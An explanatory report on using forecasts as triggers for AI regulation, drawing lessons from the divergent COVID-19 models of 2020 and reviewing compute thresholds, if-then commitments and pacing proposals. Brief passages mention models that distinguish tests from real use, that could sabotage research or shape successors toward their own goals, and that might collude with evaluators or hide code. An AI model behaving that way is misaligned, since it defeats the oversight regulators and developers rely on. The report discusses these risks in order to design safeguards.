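# Competing forecasts as triggers for AI regulation: lessons from the COVID-19 models of 2020

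## Epidemic models, AI forecasts and regulatory triggers: the basics

Most laws take effect on a set date, but several proposals for regulating artificial intelligence would bring a rule into force when a forecast passes a threshold, for instance when forecasters put the probability of some dangerous ability above a stated figure. If some competent forecasters put the probability above that figure and others put it below, it is not obvious whether the rule is in force.

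Governments faced a version of this difficulty in 2020, when they had to decide on lockdowns while epidemic models projected very different outcomes. In this report, a *trigger* is a condition, set in advance, that brings a rule or measure into force when met. *Divergence* is disagreement among forecasts or projections that is large enough to change the decision they inform. Two models do not diverge in this sense if they differ by a tenth on expected deaths but support the same measures.

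### The course of 2020

- **January.** Chinese authorities sealed off Wuhan on the 23rd. A week later the World Health Organization declared an international public health emergency.
- **Early March.** Italy announced a national lockdown on the 9th, and on the 11th the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic.
- **Mid-March.** Imperial College London published its projections on the 16th. The same day the British prime minister asked the public to avoid non-essential contact and the White House issued distancing guidelines. Britain locked down on the 23rd.
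- **Late March and April.** Rival models appeared from the University of Oxford and from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle. By early April most American states had stay-at-home orders.
- **May to August.** European governments lifted restrictions in stages. The United States had a second rise in infections over the summer.
- **September to November.** Infections climbed again across Europe. France began a second national lockdown on 30 October and England on 5 November. On 9 November Pfizer and BioNTech announced the first results showing that their vaccine worked.

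According to *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, national action in the United States and Britain came after the Imperial projections, but also after signs of the epidemic were widespread. It is not possible to tell from the dates alone whether the projections or the signs of the epidemic led the governments to act.

### How an epidemic model works

The simplest epidemic model divides a population into three groups, or compartments. S is the number of people still susceptible to the virus, I the number now infected, and R the number who have recovered or died and can no longer pass it on. A computer then moves people from group to group, day by day. New infections arise when infected people meet susceptible ones, so their number depends on the size of both groups. People leave the infected group at a rate that depends on how long an infection lasts. With N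 for the whole population:

new infections per day = β × I × (S/N)

people leaving the infected group per day = γ × I

Here β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and 1/γ is the average length of an infection in days. Dividing β by γ gives the *basic reproduction number*, R₀, which is the average number of people one infected person infects in a population with no immunity.

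Suppose R₀ is 2.5 and an infection lasts ten days, round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Then β is 0.25 and γ is 0.1. At first, when almost everyone is susceptible, the infected group grows by about 15% a day, and its *doubling time* is 4.6 days (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.15). Growth slows as the virus runs out of people to infect. Infections peak when the effective reproduction number, R₀ × S/N, falls to 1, which happens here once 60% of the population has caught the virus. A lockdown can also push the effective number below 1, because it cuts contacts and so lowers β. But most people may still be susceptible at that point, so infections can take off again when the lockdown ends.

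To estimate deaths from infections, a modeller needs the *infection fatality rate*, which is the share of all infected people who die, and the delay from infection to death, which was roughly three weeks for COVID-19. An explainer in The Conversation from the first wave distinguishes the infection fatality rate from the case fatality ratio, which counts only people with a formal diagnosis. The two can differ widely when tests are scarce and many infections are mild.

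Early COVID-19 death counts were very hard to interpret because deaths lagged infections by about three weeks and the infection fatality rate was uncertain. If 100 people die in a day and the rate is 1%, about 10,000 people caught the virus on a day three weeks earlier. Infections double about four and a half times in three weeks, so if growth has not slowed, about 230,000 people are catching it today. If the rate is 0.1%, the same 100 deaths imply 100,000 infections a day three weeks ago. In a country of 60 million, an epidemic that size would already be starting to slow because fewer people are left to infect. The same daily death count could therefore come from a country with nearly all its deaths still ahead or from one much further through its epidemic.

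### Fitting a curve instead

Another method forecasts deaths or cases without modeling how the virus spreads. The analyst chooses a family of curves with roughly the right shape, fits one to the numbers reported so far, and extends it to predict future numbers. This requires no estimate of R₀ or the fatality rate, which is an advantage when neither is known. But the choice of curve largely determines when the forecast shows growth stopping, and early data provide little evidence about when it will.

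Projections from the same data can differ widely depending on the method used to extend them. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* analyses the 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It extends one series of case counts, which stood at 2,073 in mid-July, by six months in three ways. A logistic curve, which levels off symmetrically, gives about 2,435 cases. A Gompertz curve, which levels off more gradually, gives about 3,508. Carrying the recent rate of increase forward gives about 10,839. Both flattening curves were already below the observed count on the day the projection began, which is a reason to distrust them but not to believe the highest figure.

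Disagreement between a fitted curve and a compartmental model is *structural disagreement*, meaning that it comes from how the models represent the world rather than from the values modellers put into them. Better data on the fatality rate can bring the forecasts of two compartmental models closer together, but it will not necessarily bring either forecast closer to that of a curve that doesn't use a fatality rate.

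### How people forecast AI

AI forecasting has no widely accepted equivalent of the S, I and R groups. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) and found several methods in use, none of them mature.

One way to forecast AI progress is to measure ability, plot the trend and extend it. A widely used measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI model completes 50% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR times skilled professionals as they work through tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning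 and cybersecurity. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success against task length, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours (it is usually several times faster than a person), or that it can do every job that takes a person two hours. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and succeeded only some of the time on the rest.

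If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a horizon of H hours today becomes H × 2^(t/d) hours after *t* months, so forecasts that differ modestly on *d* diverge quickly. The 2025 paper put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 11 and the faster one by about 100.

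Once every good model scores close to 100% on a test, the test no longer distinguishes between them. A *capabilities index* avoids this problem by combining a model's results on many tests into one score. The research group Epoch AI publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which drew on 41 tests in June 2026. Its method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses results from models that have taken some of the same tests to place each test's difficulty and each model's ability on one scale. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

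Other forecasters model the inputs. They estimate how much *training compute* (the total computation that goes into training a model) a given level of ability would require, then project when spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms will supply it. The more elaborate versions add a feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up AI research and the next systems arrive sooner. Such models require explicit assumptions, but some of the inputs are barely known. Estimates of the computing capacity of the human brain, which one influential model used as a yardstick, vary by orders of magnitude, as Sarma and colleagues note.

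Expert surveys ask AI researchers when they expect a milestone to arrive. Respondents know the technology but have no track record on this question, and the wording can move the median answer by decades. Forecasting panels question the same people repeatedly and sometimes include generalists with a record of accurate prediction. Prediction platforms and markets let anyone take part and reward accuracy with points or money. Their forecasts change within days of news and do well on short-term, precisely worded questions. Money staked on distant questions sits idle for years, and those questions have to be narrow enough for someone to judge the answer, which usually makes their criteria easier to meet than the milestone people care about.

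### Forecasts and conditional projections

A *forecast* is a statement of what will happen, usually with a probability or a range. A *conditional projection* is a statement of what would happen if stated assumptions held. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction and adds that people who make projections do not usually say how likely the assumptions are.

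In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) forecasts the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours and a one-in-five chance of less than about 15. That forecast can be checked when the year ends. By contrast, an estimate of the deaths a country would suffer if its government did nothing is a conditional projection, and nobody can observe those deaths once the government acts. Some AI timelines are also conditional. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives dates that assume AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and a later revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a law slowed the companies and the predicted developments did not arrive on time, that would not make the projections wrong.

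Someone deciding whether to regulate can reasonably ask what will happen if we do nothing, but the answer is hard to check afterwards. A *self-defeating forecast*, one that fails because people acted on it, is similarly hard to check, and in 2020 the public often could not tell the two apart. Specialists' terminology added to the confusion. In *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, the Imperial College modeller Marc Baguelin uses "projection" only for extending present conditions unchanged and calls a what-if exercise a "scenario". He complains that people lump all of these together as forecasts.

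Runge and colleagues describe how to turn a set of conditional projections into a forecast. One chooses scenarios that together cover the important uncertainties, gives each a probability, and combines the projections using those probabilities as weights. Assigning the probabilities is the hard part, because for a lockdown or an AI law it amounts to predicting what politicians will do.

Forecasts, unlike a lone projection, can also be tested for *calibration*, which means that events given a probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time. The test requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Weather forecasters have plenty, but nobody has them for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people), because its arrival is a single event that has not occurred.

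An *ensemble* combines several models into a single forecast by a fixed rule. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began gathering projections from many teams in December 2020, used a rule called the linear opinion pool. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub* explains that this rule preserves the variation between models. If half the teams expect a large wave and half a small one, the pooled result keeps both possibilities instead of averaging them into a medium wave that no team expects.

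### Measured triggers, forecast triggers and proxies

A *measured trigger* depends on something already observed, such as hospital admissions or a test score, while a *forecast trigger* depends on the stated probability or projected date of a future event. For example, a government could close schools when weekly admissions pass a set number, or when models give a better-than-even chance that hospitals will fill within a month. The admissions rule is simple to check but takes effect late. If people reach hospital ten days after infection, daily infections will have more than quadrupled by the time they are admitted, at the 4.6-day doubling time above. The forecast rule can take effect earlier, provided that someone has decided in advance whose models to use.

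In AI, a measured trigger is usually a *capability threshold*, a defined level of ability at which extra safeguards or rules are meant to apply. Several leading AI companies have written such thresholds into their own safety policies. Sarma and colleagues suggest observable signs that would only prompt planners to revisit their assumptions, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own.

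Measurement can reduce disagreement but not remove it. METR (2026) puts the historical error on time horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. On a trend that doubles every 3.6 months, a factor-of-two error shifts the date of crossing a threshold by 3.6 months, whereas some AI forecasts are decades apart. The choice of tasks matters more than the error bars, since METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software. In May 2026 METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it needed harder tasks to measure longer ones. An index has a different weakness as a legal trigger. Epoch AI refits all its scores together as new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if the model hasn't changed, and a model just under a statutory threshold could end up just over it.

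Training compute is a measurable proxy for the ability regulators care about. It is convenient because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Sarma and colleagues call such input thresholds comparatively easy to administer but crude, because the same compute can yield different levels of ability, companies can arrange their training to stay under the threshold, and outsiders often cannot verify the figures. Algorithms also improve each year, so the same compute yields more ability. A legislator who writes a number of operations into a statute is therefore still relying on a forecast of how much ability that amount of compute will produce by the time the rule applies.

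## Proposals to regulate AI on the strength of forecasts

Every scheme that uses a trigger to bring AI rules into force relies on a forecast. With a compute threshold, legislators make that forecast once, when they choose the number. At the other extreme, assessors would keep updating a published probability of disaster, and a high enough probability would stop a company's work. The statutes described below take the first approach, while the second exists only in essays. Several American bills and drafts, none of which passed, fall in between.

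### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also required developers to report to the government above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how his administration turned from governing AI risks to winning a race with China, while the states continued to enact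 laws.

These laws require developers to predict very little. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. SB 53 also covers a developer that has started training a model and intends to use enough compute to cross that law's threshold. In both cases, the prediction concerns the developer's own plans, and its engineers can check it with arithmetic.

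The legislator's forecast is much less certain. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, then three years after the law passes, a model trained just under the threshold will be about as capable as one that would have needed eight times the threshold at the start. Both laws address this through review, but the old threshold and the forecast behind it stay in force until officials change them. The Commission can change the European threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and California's Department of Technology must reconsider the state's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature.

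### If-then commitments

An obvious improvement is to tie the rule directly to a model's abilities. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a particular dangerous ability, its developer must have particular safeguards in place, and must delay the model if they won't be ready in time. In one of his examples, the ability is walking a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the safeguard is making sure ordinary users can't easily get that help from the model.

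Many AI companies' safety policies now take this form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted twelve companies that had published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These policies are mostly voluntary. SB 53 gives them some legal force by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but each company still chooses the abilities and the safeguards.

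An if-then commitment is triggered by a measurement, but it still needs a forecast to set its safety margin, because models keep improving while safeguards are being built. Suppose a company decides that a time horizon of 100 hours would be dangerous and that its safeguards take six months to install. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it roughly triples in that time, so the company must start work at about 32 hours. If it doubles every seven months, the company can wait until about 55. METR has published both doubling times within two years of each other. A company that relies on the slower rate when the faster one is correct will have its safeguards ready about three months late, even if it measures ability perfectly.

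A test may also measure ability imperfectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a reassuring test result is weaker evidence than it used to be.

### Estimates that companies must supply

Among current rules, the European Commission's 2025 *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* comes closest to a duty to forecast. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories define tiers of systemic risk and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that their existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other developers. The company has to explain the estimate's assumptions and uncertainties.

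The safeguards depend on a model reaching the tier, and nothing happens automatically as the estimated date approaches. Two companies can therefore submit dates five years apart and still face the same rules. This limits both the damage from a bad forecast and the usefulness of a good one. Regulators could still eventually compare the recorded estimates with what happened.

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 brings a duty into force because a forecast of AI ability has passed a set figure.

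### Bills that would let the government judge future danger

The American proposals go further by giving officials power over models that have not yet harmed anyone. The most ambitious is the SAFE AI Act. Three members of the House of Representatives, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of it on 19 November 2026. According to the announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would include safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. A discussion draft followed about two weeks later, but the act has not become law.

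Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe one bill as the first to deal directly with the pace of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow or on the resources used to build them. CAISI could also set a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as allowing a ban on fully automated AI research.

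This power is discretionary, not a trigger, because the quoted passages set no level of ability or probability at which CAISI must use it. Using it would still require forecasts. A company under a limit on growth would have to predict, before an expensive training run, whether the resulting model would exceed the limit. CAISI would have to decide how fast is too fast, based on what it expects the next few models to be able to do.

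The emergency powers would be available almost at once, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the bill would by then apply to models with time horizons 32 times longer than those of the models its drafters could examine.

Two other bills would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated its own draft bill. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the draft would let the government stop a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people.

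That test defines the size of the harm precisely but its likelihood only vaguely. A judge would have to decide what counts as imminent, presumably after hearing experts who disagree. A 30% chance of catastrophe within two years might well fail the test, while a near-certain accident next week that injured 60 people would pass it. Safety advocates complained that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the text (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

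### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a broader plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls it an early outline of possible legislation. It is an essay, although Anthropic has adopted parts of it voluntarily. He proposes five elements:

- **Risk assessments**, which a company would complete each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally.
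- **Testing and auditing** by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with a government power to block training, internal use or release.
- **Embedded evaluators**, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who check the company's safety practices.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement**, the process in which AI models help to build better AI models.
- **Pacing the frontier**, by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

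The risk assessments depend most on forecasting, because a company assessing a model at the start of training cannot test it yet and has to work from earlier models and its own plans. The capability thresholds, by contrast, are if-then commitments that the government has the power to enforce.

The speed limit can operate without a forecast. Developers could not use a new model with significantly greater capabilities to improve later models until a waiting period had passed. The wait would at first be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it. Someone would still have to decide which models count as significantly more capable, but after that the rule depends only on the number of days elapsed. Forecasts matter in choosing the length of the wait. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) models a wait of 60 to 90 days applied to every improvement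 from January 2027. In the model, this delays AI that fully automates AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both figures come from wide distributions. A legislator who wanted a delay of a year would have to set a much longer wait, and one who distrusted the model would have little other evidence for choosing its length.

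Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking models, to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland supports the power to block models but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. A good procedure can make officials give their reasons and let a company appeal, but officials would still have to decide which of two rival risk estimates to believe.

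### A ceiling on risk

Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a set of options in August 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) begins with the simplest option, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company keeps for internal use. The paper presents this pause as a stopgap. It would be fairly easy to enforce, for example by making companies spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers.

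Companies could then resume training under one of two regimes. In one, the government would set minimum shares of compute, perhaps 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that each company had published nearly all the code and results from its safety research, so they would not have to decide whether a given project was really about safety. A company that used the safety share to advance capabilities would be giving those advances to its competitors. The government would also measure capabilities, for instance with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

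The other regime restricts which models companies can use for AI research. The group's best guess is that companies should use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This slows progress and postpones the point at which a model can sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own goals.

Neither regime requires anyone to state a probability, but the group regards all these measures as imperfect proxies for risk, which it would ideally regulate directly. Independent assessors would estimate how much risk each company's activities posed, and the government would set a maximum. Lifland and colleagues give the example of limiting each company to less than 1% existential risk per month, where existential risk means, roughly, human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.

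They argue that a risk ceiling would give companies better incentives than a compute limit. Under a compute limit, a company gains nothing by choosing a safer method, since a dangerous model and a safe one use up the same allowance. Under a risk ceiling, a company would have a reason to adopt a safer algorithm even if it was ten times less efficient, and to agree with its competitors that they should all do the same. It could also go faster whenever it had a strong case that the next step was safe. Society would then have capable AI for longer before the dangerous stage, and could use it for safety research and other purposes.

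The 1% figure is only an illustration. A steady risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year. If the ceiling applied separately to each of five companies, and their risks were independent, the combined risk over a year would be about 45%. Presumably nobody intends that, so a real statute would need a ceiling for the whole industry and a way to divide it among the companies.

Lifland and colleagues themselves write that because risk assessment is subjective, the system is less robust to a malicious or incompetent government than the cruder options. One competent assessor might put a project's monthly risk at 0.1% and another at 5%, with no record of past catastrophes to show which of them is better calibrated. A government that chose the assessors could therefore largely determine the result, whether to punish a company it disliked or to approve one it favoured. Manipulating a compute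 audit in this way would be much harder.

By late 2026 the group was advising against pacing based on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) for the time being, according to the title of a newer post from the group that Lifland points to. These professional forecasters recommend limiting an input that auditors can measure. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that the government limit the share of compute that companies spend on advancing capabilities, and that auditors verify how companies divide their compute. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI research on AI, by about a year.

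### Abaluck's forecast trigger

The economist Jason Abaluck draws close to the opposite conclusion. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, would make a probability the trigger and have AI systems produce it. His scheme works as follows:

1. A government agency, or a contractor working for one, builds several forecasting systems on top of different frontier models. He calls them evaluators.
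2. Every frontier company gives the evaluators read-only access to its code, training runs and research notes.
3. Each evaluator independently estimates the probability of particular disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming that the company carries on with its current and planned research.
4. A dashboard tracks the results. A rule fixed beforehand turns the separate dangers into one headline figure, which might simply be the highest of them.
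5. If the figure passes a threshold, the company pauses frontier development and human auditors examine its safety.
6. Development resumes once the probability of disaster, on the assumption that work restarts, has fallen for a fixed period.

The rule for ending the pause is an advantage, since many other pause proposals leave that decision to politicians. The fixed period also keeps a company from repeatedly stopping and restarting as the estimate moves back and forth across the threshold. But if the audit finds nothing reassuring and nobody invents a better safeguard, the estimate will not fall and the pause will have no end date.

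#### Why not wait for the dangerous ability?

Abaluck argues against if-then commitments because achieved capabilities may be a poor guide to danger, or may show up only after a dangerous change in some ability that nobody was measuring. A wider safety margin helps when a known ability grows faster than expected, but not when there is no test for the ability. For example, a company could regularly test whether its models can write malicious code and never trigger that tripwire, even as an internal model becomes good enough to run most of the company's research.

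The evaluators might notice, because they could read the research notes and see how much work the model was doing. This seems to be the best argument for inside access. It is a weaker argument for forecasts themselves, since human inspectors with the same access could notice too, and an evaluator without a test for an ability must also guess at it. Forecasting adds time, because it can take account of a training run that the company has planned but not started.

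Abaluck says he wants appropriate speed limits on AI development, not a ban, and cites *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, for the idea. The limit would depend on forecast probabilities.

#### What a usable forecast has to specify

Nobody can enforce "AI might cause a biological disaster". Abaluck wants each forecast to be as exact as a contract on a prediction market, and lists five things it must fix. His example concerns a future OpenAI model:

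| Part of the forecast | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| The condition | OpenAI gives general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| The outcome and its severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| The deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| The place and population | Human deaths anywhere in the world |
| The model's causal role | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

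Abaluck calls these conditional forecasts. Each is a conditional projection with a probability attached. If OpenAI adds the safeguards, the forecast no longer applies and the evaluators need a new one for the revised plan. A company could therefore lower the forecast probability by changing its plan, which is what Abaluck wants. The causal clause looks the hardest to apply because, after a real attack, investigators might argue for years over whether the attackers could have carried it out without the model.

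A high forecast of this kind also shows that some action is needed, but not which action. Abaluck acknowledges that a regulator would ideally compare the risk under several possible interventions. He uses the risk of carrying on instead, because the risk under each intervention depends so heavily on its details.

#### Can AI systems make the forecasts?

Abaluck requires the evaluators to prove their accuracy against human forecasters first. Catastrophes are too rare to test this, so he would begin with events that happen often: release dates, the test scores of unreleased models, and changes in company valuations. Next would come events closer to the danger, such as biosecurity failures short of disaster, or how much a new model can speed up the training of other models. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made the training code of a small neural network run about 52 times faster,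 compared with four times for a skilled human, and Abaluck asks whether an evaluator could have predicted speedups like that. Finally, the evaluators would have to beat superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) or prediction markets on the same questions.

Abaluck's evidence so far comes from ForecastBench, a public test in which AI models and people put probabilities on future events. He finds that the best models have kept improving and are now about as accurate as the median member of the public, but still behind superforecasters. People answered only one set of questions, in July 2024, so he links the newer models to that set through two older models that took some of the same later rounds. The method is reasonable, and the gap between the two older models was steady over six rounds, but the comparison with people is still indirect. The models in that test also lacked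 inside information, which Abaluck expects to be his evaluators' main advantage. Until the models match superforecasters, he would supplement them with less frequent human forecasts.

An evaluator that proved well calibrated on release dates could still be badly wrong about pandemics, because forecasting the two requires different knowledge. Testing it on intermediate dangers reduces that risk somewhat.

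Companies and models also have reasons to cheat. A company facing a shutdown may hide information, so Abaluck proposes audits and penalties up to criminal liability. The models under evaluation might collude with the evaluators, so he would use evaluators from different developers and not tell the companies which ones. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run in sealed environments and release only probabilities, with explanations kept for the regulator. He doubts that anyone can entirely prevent models from hiding code, and suggests that the evaluators include that possibility in their estimates.

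#### The missing numbers

Abaluck doesn't say what probability should stop a company, and writes that choosing the threshold needs a separate analysis. He does note that even a modest existential risk could justify a shutdown, and that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would clearly require immediate action. The 10% figure is slightly lower than the 11% a year that the AI Futures Project's illustrative ceiling would permit.

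He also doesn't say which estimate to use when evaluators disagree. His headline figure combines different dangers, such as a biological disaster and runaway self-improvement, but each evaluator will produce its own estimate of each danger, and he wants the evaluators to differ so that they are harder to corrupt. If the threshold is 10% and three evaluators put the same danger at 2%, 6% and 15%, the company must pause under a rule that takes the highest estimate but can carry on under one that takes the median.

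## Why the 2020 epidemic models disagreed

Whether a regulator should follow the highest of several estimates or the median depends partly on why the estimates differ. In March 2020, Imperial College projected 2.2 million American deaths from COVID-19, IHME projected 81,114, and a team at Oxford calculated that two-thirds of the British population might already have caught the virus. Most of the gap between the two projections of American deaths came from different assumptions about what governments would do. Imperial and Oxford disagreed about the virus itself, and nobody yet had the data to resolve the disagreement.

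### Imperial College's simulated population

In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) adapted a computer model they had built to plan for pandemic influenza. The model, an *individual-based simulation*, follows millions of imaginary people one by one instead of moving totals between groups. It spreads these people across a map according to real population density, puts them in households that match the census, and assigns them to schools and workplaces of realistic size. An infected person can pass on the virus at home, at school or work, or in the wider community, and the team set the contact rates so that each setting accounted for about a third of infections.

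The modellers simulated a policy by changing those contacts. For school closures, for example, they raised contacts at home by 50% for students' families and contacts in the community by 25%, because children out of class still meet people.

The team took a basic reproduction number of 2.4 from the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They estimated an infection fatality rate of 0.9% (95% interval 0.4% to 1.4%) from Chinese cases, adjusted to the ages of the British population. They then set the number of infections arriving from early January so that simulated deaths matched the real count up to 14 March.

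With no control measures and no change in people's behaviour, a case the team called unlikely, 81% of the population would catch the virus, and about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. The British figure can be roughly reproduced without a simulation. If 81% of 65 million people catch the virus and 0.9% of those infected die, there are about 475,000 deaths. In a simple three-group model with the same reproduction number, 88% would catch the virus instead of 81%. The detail about households and schools matters much more for comparing policies.

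Ferguson and colleagues compared two strategies. *Mitigation* means slowing the epidemic without stopping it. The best version combined isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households and keeping the over-70s away from others for a few months. In their model, this halved deaths to about 250,000 in Britain, but patients would still have needed eight times the available intensive care beds at the peak. *Suppression* means pushing the effective reproduction number below 1, with the aim of keeping infections low until a vaccine arrives. The model projected 8,700 to 39,000 British deaths over two years if the whole population kept its distance, schools and universities closed, and people with symptoms and their households stayed at home. The number depended on how early the measures began. Without the school closures, the model projected 85,000 to 98,000 deaths.

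### IHME's borrowed curve

IHME first built its model for the University of Washington's hospitals, which needed to know how many beds and ventilators to prepare. It published national figures on 26 March. The method was curve fitting. For each place, IHME fitted this formula to the deaths reported so far:

cumulative death rate on day t = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α × (t − β))]

Here erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that gives the running total under a bell curve. The final death rate is p, α sets how fast deaths rise, and β is the day when daily deaths peak. A bell curve is symmetrical, so the formula makes daily deaths fall as fast as they rose.

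Early in an epidemic, it is hard to estimate the final toll (p) or the timing of the peak (β) from a place's own deaths. IHME therefore used data from places further along, and at first only Wuhan had a complete curve. The modellers counted the days between a place's death rate passing 0.31 per million and its government adopting school closures, business closures, stay-at-home orders and travel restrictions, with partial credit for one or two of these measures. They used Wuhan's experience to estimate how much a delay raised the final toll or postponed the peak. If an American state had not yet adopted all the measures, they assumed it would do so within a week.

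GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that the forecast American total had been as high as 93,000 and as low as 60,000 by late April. In early May IHME (2020) replaced the model with a hybrid that included transmission, and the total nearly doubled.

| Date of projection (2020) | US deaths by early August | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242–162,106 |
| 5 April | 81,766 | 49,431–136,401 |
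| 8 April | 60,415 | |
| 22 April | 67,641 | |
| Start of May | 72,433 | |
| 4 May (hybrid model) | 134,475 | 95,092–242,890 |
| 10 May (hybrid model) | 137,184 | 102,783–223,489 |

IHME's 5 April total had a range of 49,431 to 136,401. Only three days later, the estimate fell by a quarter, as CNN reported at the time. The last figure in the table comes from IHME's *People Begin Moving About as States Open Up* (2020).

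IHME's *New COVID-19 forecasts for Europe* (2020) projected 66,314 deaths in the United Kingdom by August, with a peak of 2,932 a day on 17 April. IHME at first published the wrong uncertainty ranges because of an upload error, and its *Correction in Uncertainty Intervals for Cumulative COVID-19 Death Forecasts in Europe* (2020) put the UK range at 14,573 to 219,211 deaths.

### Oxford and the hidden epidemic

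In late March, Lourenço, Paton and colleagues asked in *Fundamental principles of epidemic spread* how large an epidemic could already have happened without anyone noticing. They used an ordinary compartmental model but assumed that only a small share of the population was vulnerable to severe disease. In the model, about 14% of vulnerable people who caught the virus would die, on average 17 days after infection, so the infection fatality rate was the vulnerable share multiplied by 0.14.

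Researchers at the University of Oxford fitted their model to the first 15 days of British deaths, from 5 to 19 March. If 1% of people were vulnerable to severe disease, which implies a fatality rate of 0.14%, 36% to 40% of the population had caught the virus by 19 March, depending on the reproduction number. If only 0.1% were vulnerable, the fatality rate was 0.014% and 68% had already caught it. All these versions closely reproduced the recorded deaths.

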